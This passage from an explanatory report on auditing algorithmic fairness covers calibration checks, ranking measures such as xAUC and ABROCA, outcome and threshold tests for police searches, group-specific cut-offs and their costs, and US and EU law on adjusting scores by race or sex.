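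It makes sense to check first whether the scores are accurate, especially near the cut-off. In group H, 80% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, so the gap comes from scores that are 0.2 too low. G has the same scores as H, but they are correct. They also lie as far from G's base rate as C's scores do from C's, so the gap comes from G's lower base rate. D has correct scores and the same base rate as C, but its scores are much closer to that base rate, so the institution knows less about D's members. Gaps between real groups usually have several causes, and an auditor can estimate each one's share by changing one feature at a time, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. The margin complement audit can also show how much of a gap in selection rates comes from rounding.

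These checks all rely on the recorded outcome. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed them.

The last step is to repeat the calculations at nearby cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.5, half of every group gets a yes, and H has the same error rates as C. *AdapFair* (2024) warns that a small change in the cut-off can make equal selection rates unequal, and that a cut-off that equalises them in one dataset may not do so in another. If a gap exists only in a narrow range of cut-offs, it probably depends on a cluster of people with similar scores. A gap that persists across a wide range more likely reflects a general difference between the groups. Neither pattern shows which cut-off the institution should use.

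### Why equal performance can mislead

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. Even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ in their circumstances. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate predictions serve every group's interests, which is more plausible for medical treatment than for detention.

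Two groups can have equal error rates even when the same score means a different risk in each. Suppose that in two groups of equal size, 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it have a certain symptom. The disease affects half of one group and a fifth of the other. A model that knows only the symptom gives everyone who has it a score of about 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.5, the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group. But among people with that score, 80% have the disease in the first group and only 50% in the second.

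Pfohl and colleagues suggest testing possible explanations for a gap in error rates. To test the distribution of scores, the auditor reweights the whole population until its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then compares its error rates with that group's. In the main example, with a cut-off of 0.5, reweighting all 2,000 people to match group A gives a false positive rate of 32%, and matching group B gives 4.3%. These are the groups' own rates, so the distribution of scores explains the whole gap. If people in one group had the outcome more often than people with the same score in the other, part of the gap would generally remain.

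Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. When their model for predicting public health insurance did not use race, people with the same score had public coverage at different rates in nearly all racial groups. For a model predicting incomes above $50,000, they found a difference only in the group labelled "Other".

A model can pass this test without being good. The bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone would pass, because Black and White applicants with the same score repaid equally often. Scores can also look accurate in the data but be wrong for the wider population if a person's chance of being in the data depends on both their outcome and their group. The auditor cannot detect this without knowing how people came to be in the data.

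### Measures that use no cut-off

Some institutions use scores to set interest rates or decide whom to help first, so no single cut-off determines the result. Auditors then often use the *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, to measure how well the scores rank people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. The ROC curve plots the share of people with the outcome who get a yes against the false positive rate, for every possible cut-off.

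The AUC is 0.73 in group A and 0.67 in group B, which looks like a modest difference. But it only compares people within the same group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the *xAUC*, which compares people across groups:

xAUC(A, B) = P(a person in A with the outcome scores higher than a person in B without it).

Here, xAUC(A, B) is 0.90, but xAUC(B, A) is only 0.44. A person in B who has the outcome is therefore more likely to score below a person in A who doesn't have it than above them.

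Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data and found a similar contrast. They compared pairs of defendants in which one reoffended and the other did not. When both were of the same race, the model ranked the pair correctly 74% of the time for Black defendants and 70% for White defendants. Northpointe had used similar accuracy within each race to defend COMPAS. But the model was correct for only 60% of pairs in which the Black defendant did not reoffend and the White defendant did, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. An xAUC gap like this one does not prove unfairness any more than an error-rate gap does, since A and B have a large xAUC gap even though their scores are calibrated.

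*ABROCA* is the area between two groups' ROC curves. It counts differences in either direction, so they do not cancel out when the curves cross.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, use a condition called *strong demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates at every cut-off and so holds only if both groups have the same distribution of scores. They measure departures from it by averaging the gap in selection rates over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. They prove that this average equals the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

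The table compares C with the other three groups on each measure. The AUC in C is 0.80.

| | D | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in this group | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Area between its ROC curve and C's | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| xAUC(C, this group) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| xAUC(this group, C) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Average gap in selection rates over all cut-offs | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
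| Gap in selection rates at 0.7 | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |

H and C have the same AUC and no area between their curves, although H's scores are 0.2 too low and nobody in H gets a yes. Both measures depend only on the order of scores within each group, so lowering every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change them. The two xAUC values are equal for C and D, even though the false negative rate is 20% in C and 100% in D.

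The gap in selection rates, averaged over all cut-offs, can also be small when the gap at the cut-off in use is large. In the hiring case, the average gap is 2 percentage points, but the gap at a cut-off of one half is 100 points. Error rates can differ even under perfect strong demographic parity, where selection rates match at every cut-off. Suppose another group had the same scores as C, but only 50% of its people at 0.8 and 10% at 0.2 had the outcome. With a cut-off of 0.7, the false positive rate would be 36% in that group and 20% in C.

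Random variation also tends to make ABROCA show a difference where none exists, because an area cannot be negative. In simulations with no true difference, *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found a median ABROCA of 0.08 with 100 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) recommends shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce a larger area between the groups' ROC curves than the real data. With 1,000 test cases, this test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Even 2,000 cases were too few to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably. They were also too few for a difference of 0.1 when 90% of people were in one group or had the same outcome.

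### Testing for unequal standards without scores

People outside an institution often know only whom it selected and what happened next. They can compare groups by selection rate, which is a *benchmark test*, or by how often the decisions succeed, which is an *outcome test*, proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally reliable Black applicants.

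The outcome test is unreliable because a group's success rate averages over everyone the institution selected, not only those who barely qualified. This problem is called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which police officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for White drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same cut-off to both groups.

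Simoiu and colleagues developed the *threshold test* to estimate the cut-offs themselves. They assumed that officers estimate each driver's chance of carrying contraband and search everyone above a cut-off, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department. They also assumed that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the cut-off, the average chance and how much the chances vary. But the data give only two figures, the search rate and the success rate. The researchers therefore assume that the average and the variation each combine one effect of race with one effect of the department. They can then use differences between departments to estimate the cut-offs.

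They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Black drivers, the benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results in 42 departments. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of White drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against White drivers. The threshold test estimated a cut-off of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think their threshold test result is more likely to be correct, partly because officers in Raleigh more often reported seeing suspected contraband before searching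 Black drivers. Some of those searches would then be very likely to succeed, which would raise the average success rate for Black drivers.

The estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, which the data cannot fully confirm. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that understanding and running the test takes considerable statistical knowledge, which discourages less technically trained practitioners from using it.

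*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) presents a test that needs only each group's selection rate and success rate. It combines the benchmark test, which compares selection rates, with the outcome test, which compares success rates among those selected. It finds unequal standards when the two tests agree, as when one group gets loans less often but repays them more often.

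The combined test is reliable if the groups' risks meet the monotone likelihood ratio condition from Camp's theorem. Under a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher selection rate and a success rate at least as high as the other group's. The benchmark test suggests that the other group faces a stricter standard, while the outcome test suggests the reverse or finds no difference, so the combined result is inconclusive. Raising one group's cut-off lowers its selection rate and raises its success rate. If both tests suggest a stricter standard for the same group, that group must face a higher cut-off.

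Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loan applicants, law students, COMPAS defendants and police stops. In simulations based on these data, the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive, but it was conclusive less often when base rates differed more.

A study of 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022 used the test and found that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than White people, and 32 searched Hispanic people on weaker evidence than White people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested bias against White people relative to Black people in about a third of the agencies.

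The new test can still fail, as it does in the main example. With a cut-off of 0.5, B has a lower selection rate than A (10% against 50%) and a higher success rate (70% against 68%). An auditor using the test would conclude that B faces a higher cut-off, although both groups face the same one. This is possible because the example does not meet the likelihood ratio condition.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applies the test to peer review and estimates how badly the condition would have to fail to change the result. It compares the variance of reviewers' scores across groups. The ratio of the variances was between 0.91 and 1.01, while the estimated ratios at which the result would change were 9.4 or higher. But these estimates come from a simplified index, not from Gaebler and Goel's theorem. In the main example, the test gives the wrong answer even though the variance of A's scores is only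 1.6 times that of B's.

The test can also miss discrimination. The bank that used only neighbourhood accepted far fewer Black applicants than White ones, but 90% of the accepted applicants in each group would repay. The success rates are equal, so the result is inconclusive. A test for unequal cut-offs cannot detect that an institution ignored useful facts when it calculated the scores.

### Small groups and acceptable gaps

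Chance alone can produce large gaps between small groups. Suppose two groups have the same underlying false positive rate of 20%, and an audit includes 50 people without the outcome from each. The measured rates will differ by 16 percentage points or more in about one of every 20 audits. With 5,000 people from each group, a difference of 1.6 points or more would be equally rare.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and Bonchi, 2025) uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, such as older women from one ethnic minority. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the test to detect a gap of a given size. An auditor who finds no significant gap should therefore report the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

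The groups an auditor chooses may also miss the people for whom a model performs worst. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) search for such groups by repeatedly splitting patients on the characteristic most strongly linked to errors in the scores. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, accuracy consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. They note that measures using a cut-off draw on fewer patients, which makes problems harder to detect.

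A regulator may allow a small gap, and the auditor then has to establish whether the true gap exceeds that tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) uses different tests for certifying a violation and for giving an early warning. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and an auditor measures a gap of 8, but the data are also consistent with a true gap of 4. This evidence is too weak to certify a violation but may justify an investigation. The early-warning tests catch more real violations but also raise more false alarms when the true gap is near the tolerance.

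In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), auditors query a model one case at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. When the gap between groups was close to the tolerance, they often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion. Comparing selection rates among people with the outcome took more data than comparing overall selection rates, because only people with the outcome count. In group B, they are 300 of 1,000 people.

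### Missing scores, groups and outcomes

An auditor who sees only decisions can measure selection rates but cannot check calibration or try other cut-offs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that access to scores sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries an audit needed. But their score-based tests compare average scores, not decisions, so those tests would miss most of the gap in the hiring case.

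Many institutions do not know every person's group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed it more often, in 54%. Tomar concludes that auditors should publish the rate of change between such reruns as a baseline beside their results. The study hid labels only while building the models and used the complete labels to measure the gaps, so it does not show that missing labels are harmless.

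Rudoler and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how one model treats people from uncertainty about what another training sample would have produced. An auditor checking whether a model already in use treats groups differently should report only the first kind. The paper cites research on insurance pricing in which the wrong calculation exaggerated the uncertainty and obscured discrimination.

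Auditing a system is even harder when outcomes are known only for people who got one of the two decisions. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it calculates error rates among accepted applicants alone, the false negative rate will be zero in every group, because none of them were rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selection rates avoid this problem because they do not depend on outcomes.

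When outcomes are known only for people the system accepted, an auditor can calculate the range of possible error rates, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does for measures of accuracy and fairness. Suppose a bank uses a cut-off of 0.5 to decide which people in group B get loans. It sees 70 of its 100 borrowers repay, but it doesn't know how many of the 900 people it refused would have repaid. The false negative rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 900 would have repaid, to 93%, if all of them would have.

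Another response is to predict the missing outcomes with a model. Adding up the scores of the 900 refused applicants gives an estimate of 230 who would have repaid, and so a false negative rate of 77%. This estimate is correct only because the scores are calibrated, which the audit is supposed to check. Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would provide real evidence, although the bank would lose money on some loans.

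In medicine, the decision can also change the outcome. If doctors treat patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of them will die than the model predicted. Neher and Wolfson warn that an accurate model can then seem to overestimate risk, especially in groups that receive more treatment. They estimate what would have happened to each patient without treatment, but this works only if the records include the facts that doctors used to decide whom to treat.

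## Setting a separate cut-off for each group

An institution that finds an error-rate gap between groups can try to close it by keeping the scores and applying a different cut-off to each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to choose these cut-offs so that they lead to as few wrong decisions as possible. Their method requires each person's score and group, and past data on how often people in each group with each score had the outcome. It doesn't require access to the model, so a college or hospital could use it with software from an outside vendor.

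### Which error rates a group can reach

The method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the *detection rate* (100% minus the false negative rate) against the false positive rate. These are the points on the curves in the main example:

| Cut-off | A: false positive rate | A: detection rate | B: false positive rate | B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8% | 32% | 1.4% | 13.3% |
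| 0.5 | 32% | 68% | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 92% | 25.7% | 56.7% |

Choosing between two cut-offs at random gives the points in between. If a coin toss sets each person's cut-off in B at 0.5 or 0.3, everyone who scores 0.6 or above gets a yes, and so do about half of those who score 0.4. B's rates are then 15% and 40%, midway between the two rows. An institution can also reach points below the curve by deciding some cases by lottery, whatever the score, but no rule based on these scores can reach a point above it.

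Hardt and colleagues propose a weaker and a stronger requirement. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal detection rates, so the two groups' points must be at the same height. *Equalised odds* requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie on or below both curves. The institution then picks the available point with the lowest expected loss.

### Matching detection rates in the main example

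With a single cut-off of 0.5, the detection rate is 68% in A and 23.3% in B. To raise B's rate to 68% while keeping A's cut-off at 0.5, the institution must say yes to 204 of the 300 people in B who have the outcome. Saying yes to everyone in B who scores 0.4 or above includes 170 of them. The other 34 have to come from the 130 who score 0.2, so the institution must also say yes to 26% of everyone in B with that score.

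| Group B | Cut-off of 0.5 | Matching A's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a yes | 100 | 520 |
| Wrong yeses | 30 | 316 |
| Wrong noes | 230 | 96 |
| Total errors | 260 | 412 |
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 39% |

The gap in false negative rates disappears, but B's false positive rate, which was far below A's 32%, is now well above it. About 170 people in B with a 20% risk get a yes, while 300 people in A with a 40% risk get a no.

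By the cost formula, a cut-off of 0.2 is right only if a wrong no is four times as bad as a wrong yes, while A's cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the two are equally bad. Supporters of a single cut-off would ask why the harms should differ so much between the groups. Someone who values equal detection rates for their own sake could accept the extra errors to achieve them.

Whether people in B benefit depends on what a yes leads to. If a yes leads to a cancer scan, 134 more people who will develop cancer are offered one. If it leads to detention, 286 more people who would not have offended are locked up.

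Choosing a detection rate between A's and B's would lead to fewer errors than raising B's rate to A's. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best shared rate is 56.7%. To reach it, the institution says yes to everyone in B who scores 0.4 or above, and to everyone in A who scores 0.8 and 69% of those in A who score 0.6. The two groups together then have 649 errors, compared with 732 when B's rate is raised to A's and 580 under the single cut-off.

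If there are only 600 places, equalizing the detection rates requires moving 176 of them from people in A with a score of 0.6 to people in B with a score of 0.4. The detection rate is then 47% in both groups, and the number of correct yeses falls from 410 to 375.

### Equalising both error rates

Equalised odds is harder to achieve. B cannot match A's current rates, because at a false positive rate of 32%, B's scores allow a detection rate of only 60%. Equalising the rates would require more informative scores for B or worse decisions for A.

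At false positive rates above about 7%, B's curve is lower than A's, so it sets the limit for both groups. The point with the fewest errors, 655 in total, has a false positive rate of 25.7% and a detection rate of 56.7%. The institution can reach it in B with a simple cut-off of 0.4. In A, the same false positive rate would allow a detection rate of 58.6%, so the institution has to make less accurate decisions than A's scores allow. For example, it could say yes to everyone in A with a score of 0.8, 64% of those at 0.6 and 6% of those at 0.4. Some people in A would then get a no while others with lower scores got a yes.

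Philosophers and lawyers call it "levelling down" when a rule achieves equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. Tomar found evidence of it in four prediction tasks based on US census data. Cut-offs chosen for equalised odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy. Part of the loss came from a change in how many people got a yes. On a measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

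### Who pays for the correction

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers, and assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A bad loan therefore costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a reliable customer.

| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
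|---|---|
| The credit score in each group at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| The same credit score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The credit scores predicted default best for White borrowers, and the lender could not take advantage of this under equalised odds.

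Hardt and colleagues see this drawback as an advantage. A lender with poor information about a small group can normally refuse its members. If the law required equal detection rates, the lender would lose money on its poor predictions and would have a reason to collect better data. This argument is convincing for lending, where the institution bears much of the loss, but weaker for detention, where the people wrongly detained suffer most of the harm.

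Hardt and colleagues also construct two cases in which a correction has the same numerical effect but treats race differently. In the first, a lender's score combines financial behaviour with the applicant's race, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, and the correction removes the contribution of race. In the second, the score depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the correction adjusts it by race. Scores, groups and outcomes have the same statistics in both cases, so an auditor with only these data cannot tell whether the correction would stop the lender from using race or cause it to do so.

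They prove that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the corrected decisions are close to the best that satisfy the requirement. This guarantee does not hold without good scores. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show that correcting a model after training can give much worse results than building the requirement into the training.

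The bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone shows how a correction can go wrong. It accepted 23% of the Black applicants who would have repaid and 83% of the White ones. The most profitable way to equalise these rates with the same scores is to refuse another 577 White applicants. This cuts the bank's expected profit from 400 units to 169 and gives no additional Black applicants a loan. Using credit records would instead raise the profit and cut the gap between the rates from 60 percentage points to 11.

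### Equalising predictive values

An institution may instead want predictive parity, where a yes is equally likely to be correct in every group, and so is a no. Benger and Ligett's algorithm applies to predictive values the approach that Hardt and colleagues applied to error rates. It takes scores calibrated within groups and finds which pairs of positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) each group can reach.

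For a group with base rate p and selection rate m,

p = m × PPV + (1 − m) × FOR.

On a graph of PPV against FOR, all the pairs available at a given selection rate therefore lie on a straight line through the point where both equal the base rate. Accepting the highest scores first gives the pair furthest from that point, and deciding a share of cases by lottery moves the pair back toward it. Repeating this for every selection rate gives the full region that the group can reach.

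Predictive parity is possible wherever the groups' regions overlap. Benger and Ligett prove that the pair with the lowest expected cost lies on the edge of the overlap. Their algorithm calculates the expected cost along this edge.

Scores are 0.2 and 0.8 in group C, and 0.4 and 0.6 in group D. The most informative decisions possible in D give a positive predictive value of 60% and a false omission rate of 40%. Separate cut-offs cannot produce that pair in C, but a wider lottery can, in which the lender accepts two thirds of the people with a score of 0.8 and one third of those with a score of 0.2. This achieves parity, but only by making the lender's decisions about C as uninformed as its decisions about D.

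In the main example, the lowest number of errors under predictive parity is 640. One way to reach it is to say yes to everyone who scores 0.6 or above and, among those who score 0.4, to 80% in A and 24% in B. The table compares this rule with the others, with A's figure first.

| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 0.5 | 32%, 4% | 32%, 77% | 68%, 70% | 580 |
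| Equal opportunity, fewest errors | 24%, 26% | 43%, 43% | 70%, 49% | 649 |
| Equalised odds, fewest errors | 26%, 26% | 43%, 43% | 69%, 49% | 655 |
| Predictive parity | 61%, 9% | 13%, 69% | 59%, 59% | 640 |

Cut-offs that achieve predictive parity widen both error-rate gaps compared with the single cut-off, while cut-offs that achieve equalised odds make a yes much less reliable in group B than in group A. An institution therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants before adjusting the cut-offs.

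Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on three datasets, using accuracy as the measure of cost.

| Data and groups | Accuracy with a cut-off of one half | Accuracy with predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, Black and White borrowers | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| COMPAS, Black and White defendants | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| Income in California, women and men | 81.9% | 81.7% |

The losses are small, but the corrections did not always help the group that critics worry about. In the credit data, 79% of approved Black borrowers repaid, compared with 91% of approved White borrowers. The algorithm raised the Black figure to 91% by being stricter with Black borrowers, so fewer of them would get loans. For COMPAS, it labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend at scores of 5 or higher, while its rule for White defendants was closest to a cut-off of 6. Someone who objected to the higher false positive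 rate for Black defendants would probably think this made the problem worse.

The method also depends on good calibration. In the worst case, the remaining gap between groups in either predictive value is twice the largest calibration error. With many groups, there may be no pair of positive and negative predictive values that every group can reach. Benger and Ligett suggest that researchers then look for rules that minimize the differences.

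### Results in practice

The most common way to apply separate cut-offs is ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Fairlearn software library based on the method of Hardt and colleagues. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested it in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and agricultural lending, health care and education. Two of these used the same law school data. Narla trained three types of model in each evaluation but, in three evaluations, applied the tool to only two of them, giving 21 combinations of model and evaluation. Narla first set the tool to equalise selection rates.

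| Largest gap in selection rates before correction | Combinations | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the law school data, the tool reduced a 35-point gap to 3 points. The failures with large gaps seem to be mostly measurement problems. Four of the five disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test data, for instance, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a change in one or two decisions could determine the size of the largest gap. The fifth disappeared when the tool chose its cut-offs using data the model had not been trained on.

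The evidence that the tool harms systems with small gaps is limited. It comes from four combinations in two lending datasets, and the largest increase in the gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A gap that starts near zero also has little room to shrink. When Narla set the tool to equalise error rates instead, the gap shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations.

Narrowing the gap between groups can greatly change the predictions for all of them. In data from the online lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool removed nearly all of this difference, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of this increase came from the tool's settings, which gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and non-defaulters.

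In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six corrections for an early warning system. Colleges use these systems to find new students who may not finish their programme, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers could not access the college's commercial system, so they built a similar one and treated it as if they could not change it. They tested the corrections on 42,138 records that they had not used to build the model.

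In this system, a yes means that the model predicts a student will succeed, and advisers contact only students who get a no. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom nobody contacts. The table shows the original decisions and three of the corrections.

| | Predicted to succeed: domestic | International | Struggling students missed: domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
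| Separate cut-offs | 47% | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| Changing borderline predictions | 71% | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| Changing predictions that seem biased | 76% | 96% | 44% | 77% |

Only one of the six methods set a fixed cut-off for each group. It aimed to predict success for half of each group and came fairly close. It also found many more struggling students, but wrongly flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed, up from 2%. Advisers would have had to contact about half of all students, when they could realistically reach 8% to 25%. But McConvey and colleagues chose the 50% target, and a higher one would have flagged fewer students. The result is therefore evidence against setting a target without regard to advisers' capacity, more than against separate cut-offs in general.

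The methods in the last two rows treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and gave its members more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often, so both methods widened the gap. One left 77% of struggling international students without contact. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate, one method narrowed the gap and the other changed nothing.

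Another method nearly equalised the share of successful women and men whom the model identified correctly, by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The other two methods changed few predictions. McConvey and colleagues conclude that the corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. They use "fairness theatre" to describe corrections that improve a college's fairness figures but leave students with the same errors or worse ones.

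Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, reached a similar conclusion using records of 366,825 courses of treatment for opioid addiction. They tested three corrections, including ThresholdOptimizer. These reduced particular gaps between groups, but often raised error rates for other patients or made the predictions less accurate overall.

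### Race-adjusted test scores in the United States

The US government used a form of separate cut-offs in the 1980s. Public employment offices gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and referred those with high scores to employers. According to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account, the US Employment Service introduced "within-group scoring" in 1981, which converted each applicant's result to a percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. A handout told applicants that they were being compared with people nationwide.

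Ranking people within their own group has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off. In the main example, a person in B with a score of 0.4 ranks above 65% of their group, while a person in A with a score of 0.6 ranks above only 50% of theirs. An employer who hired from the top percentile down would choose the person from B first.

The Department of Labor asked an expert committee to examine the policy, and the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) set out the committee's findings. The committee saw statistical grounds for continuing the adjustments. It thought they were necessary to give qualified Black and Hispanic applicants the same chance of referral as White applicants, according to the Portland Observer's *Racially Based Score Adjustments Deemed Justified for Widely Used Employment Test* (1989).

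The test predicted job performance only modestly, so it rejected many people who could have done the work. These mistakes fell more heavily on minority applicants, which is an argument for equal detection rates. Thorndike had described the same effect in 1971.

Congress rejected the policy two years later. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban had bipartisan support and almost no opposition. It applies even if the adjustment makes the test fairer or more accurate.

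### The law in 2026

The 1991 ban is still in force, so a US employer that used the methods of Hardt and colleagues or of Benger and Ligett to set different cut-offs by race on a hiring test would almost certainly break it. The employer can still lower the cut-off for everyone or choose a different test, and may have to do one or the other if it cannot justify the existing cut-off. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. White or male applicants who lose out because of a separate cut-off can therefore sue on the same terms as other applicants.

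Physical tests are a partial exception. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different minimums for men and women can be lawful if meeting them takes the same level of fitness. The court relied on physical differences between the sexes, so its reasoning gives little support to separate cut-offs by race.

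Outside employment, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, although it allows special programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop for-profit lenders from basing these programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex. Courts and police forces must follow the Constitution, which allows government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means. The Supreme Court applied that standard in 2023 when it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

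The European Union's equality directives prohibit direct discrimination by race or sex in employment and in many services, though the EU has no specific ban on separate cut-offs. The directives allow some "positive action" to make up for disadvantage. The limits are clearest for sex. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified candidates of the other sex. A hiring system that accepted women with lower scores than men it rejected would face the same objection. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court also struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different prices, even when accurate statistics supported the difference.

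To set separate cut-offs, an institution also needs to know which group each person belongs to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Act's duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. The exception does not override the equality directives, so a provider could lawfully use data on ethnicity to find a gap and still not be allowed to close it by setting a separate cut-off for each ethnic group.

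## Better information, randomised decisions and graded responses

Separate cut-offs change who gets a yes, but not the scores. An institution can also try to narrow a gap by changing the scores, or by replacing the hard cut-off with a lottery, a second decision or several levels of response.

### Learning more about people

With a cut-off of 0.7, a lender approves half of group C and nobody in group D, whose scores are all 0.4 or 0.6 because the lender knows less about them. Suppose the lender collects enough facts about D to give each member a score of 0.2 or 0.8, as in C. Of the 500 people who had 0.6, 333 move up to 0.8, and so do 167 of the 500 who had 0.4. The lender now approves half of D, and both error rates are 20%, as in C.

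The effect on D's members depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, half of D gets a yes before and after the change, but 167 people gain a yes and another 167 lose one. Both error rates fall from 40% to 20%. At 0.3, everyone in D gets a yes before the change and only half do afterwards. Better information makes the two groups' results equal in all three cases, but it doesn't always help the group the lender learns about.

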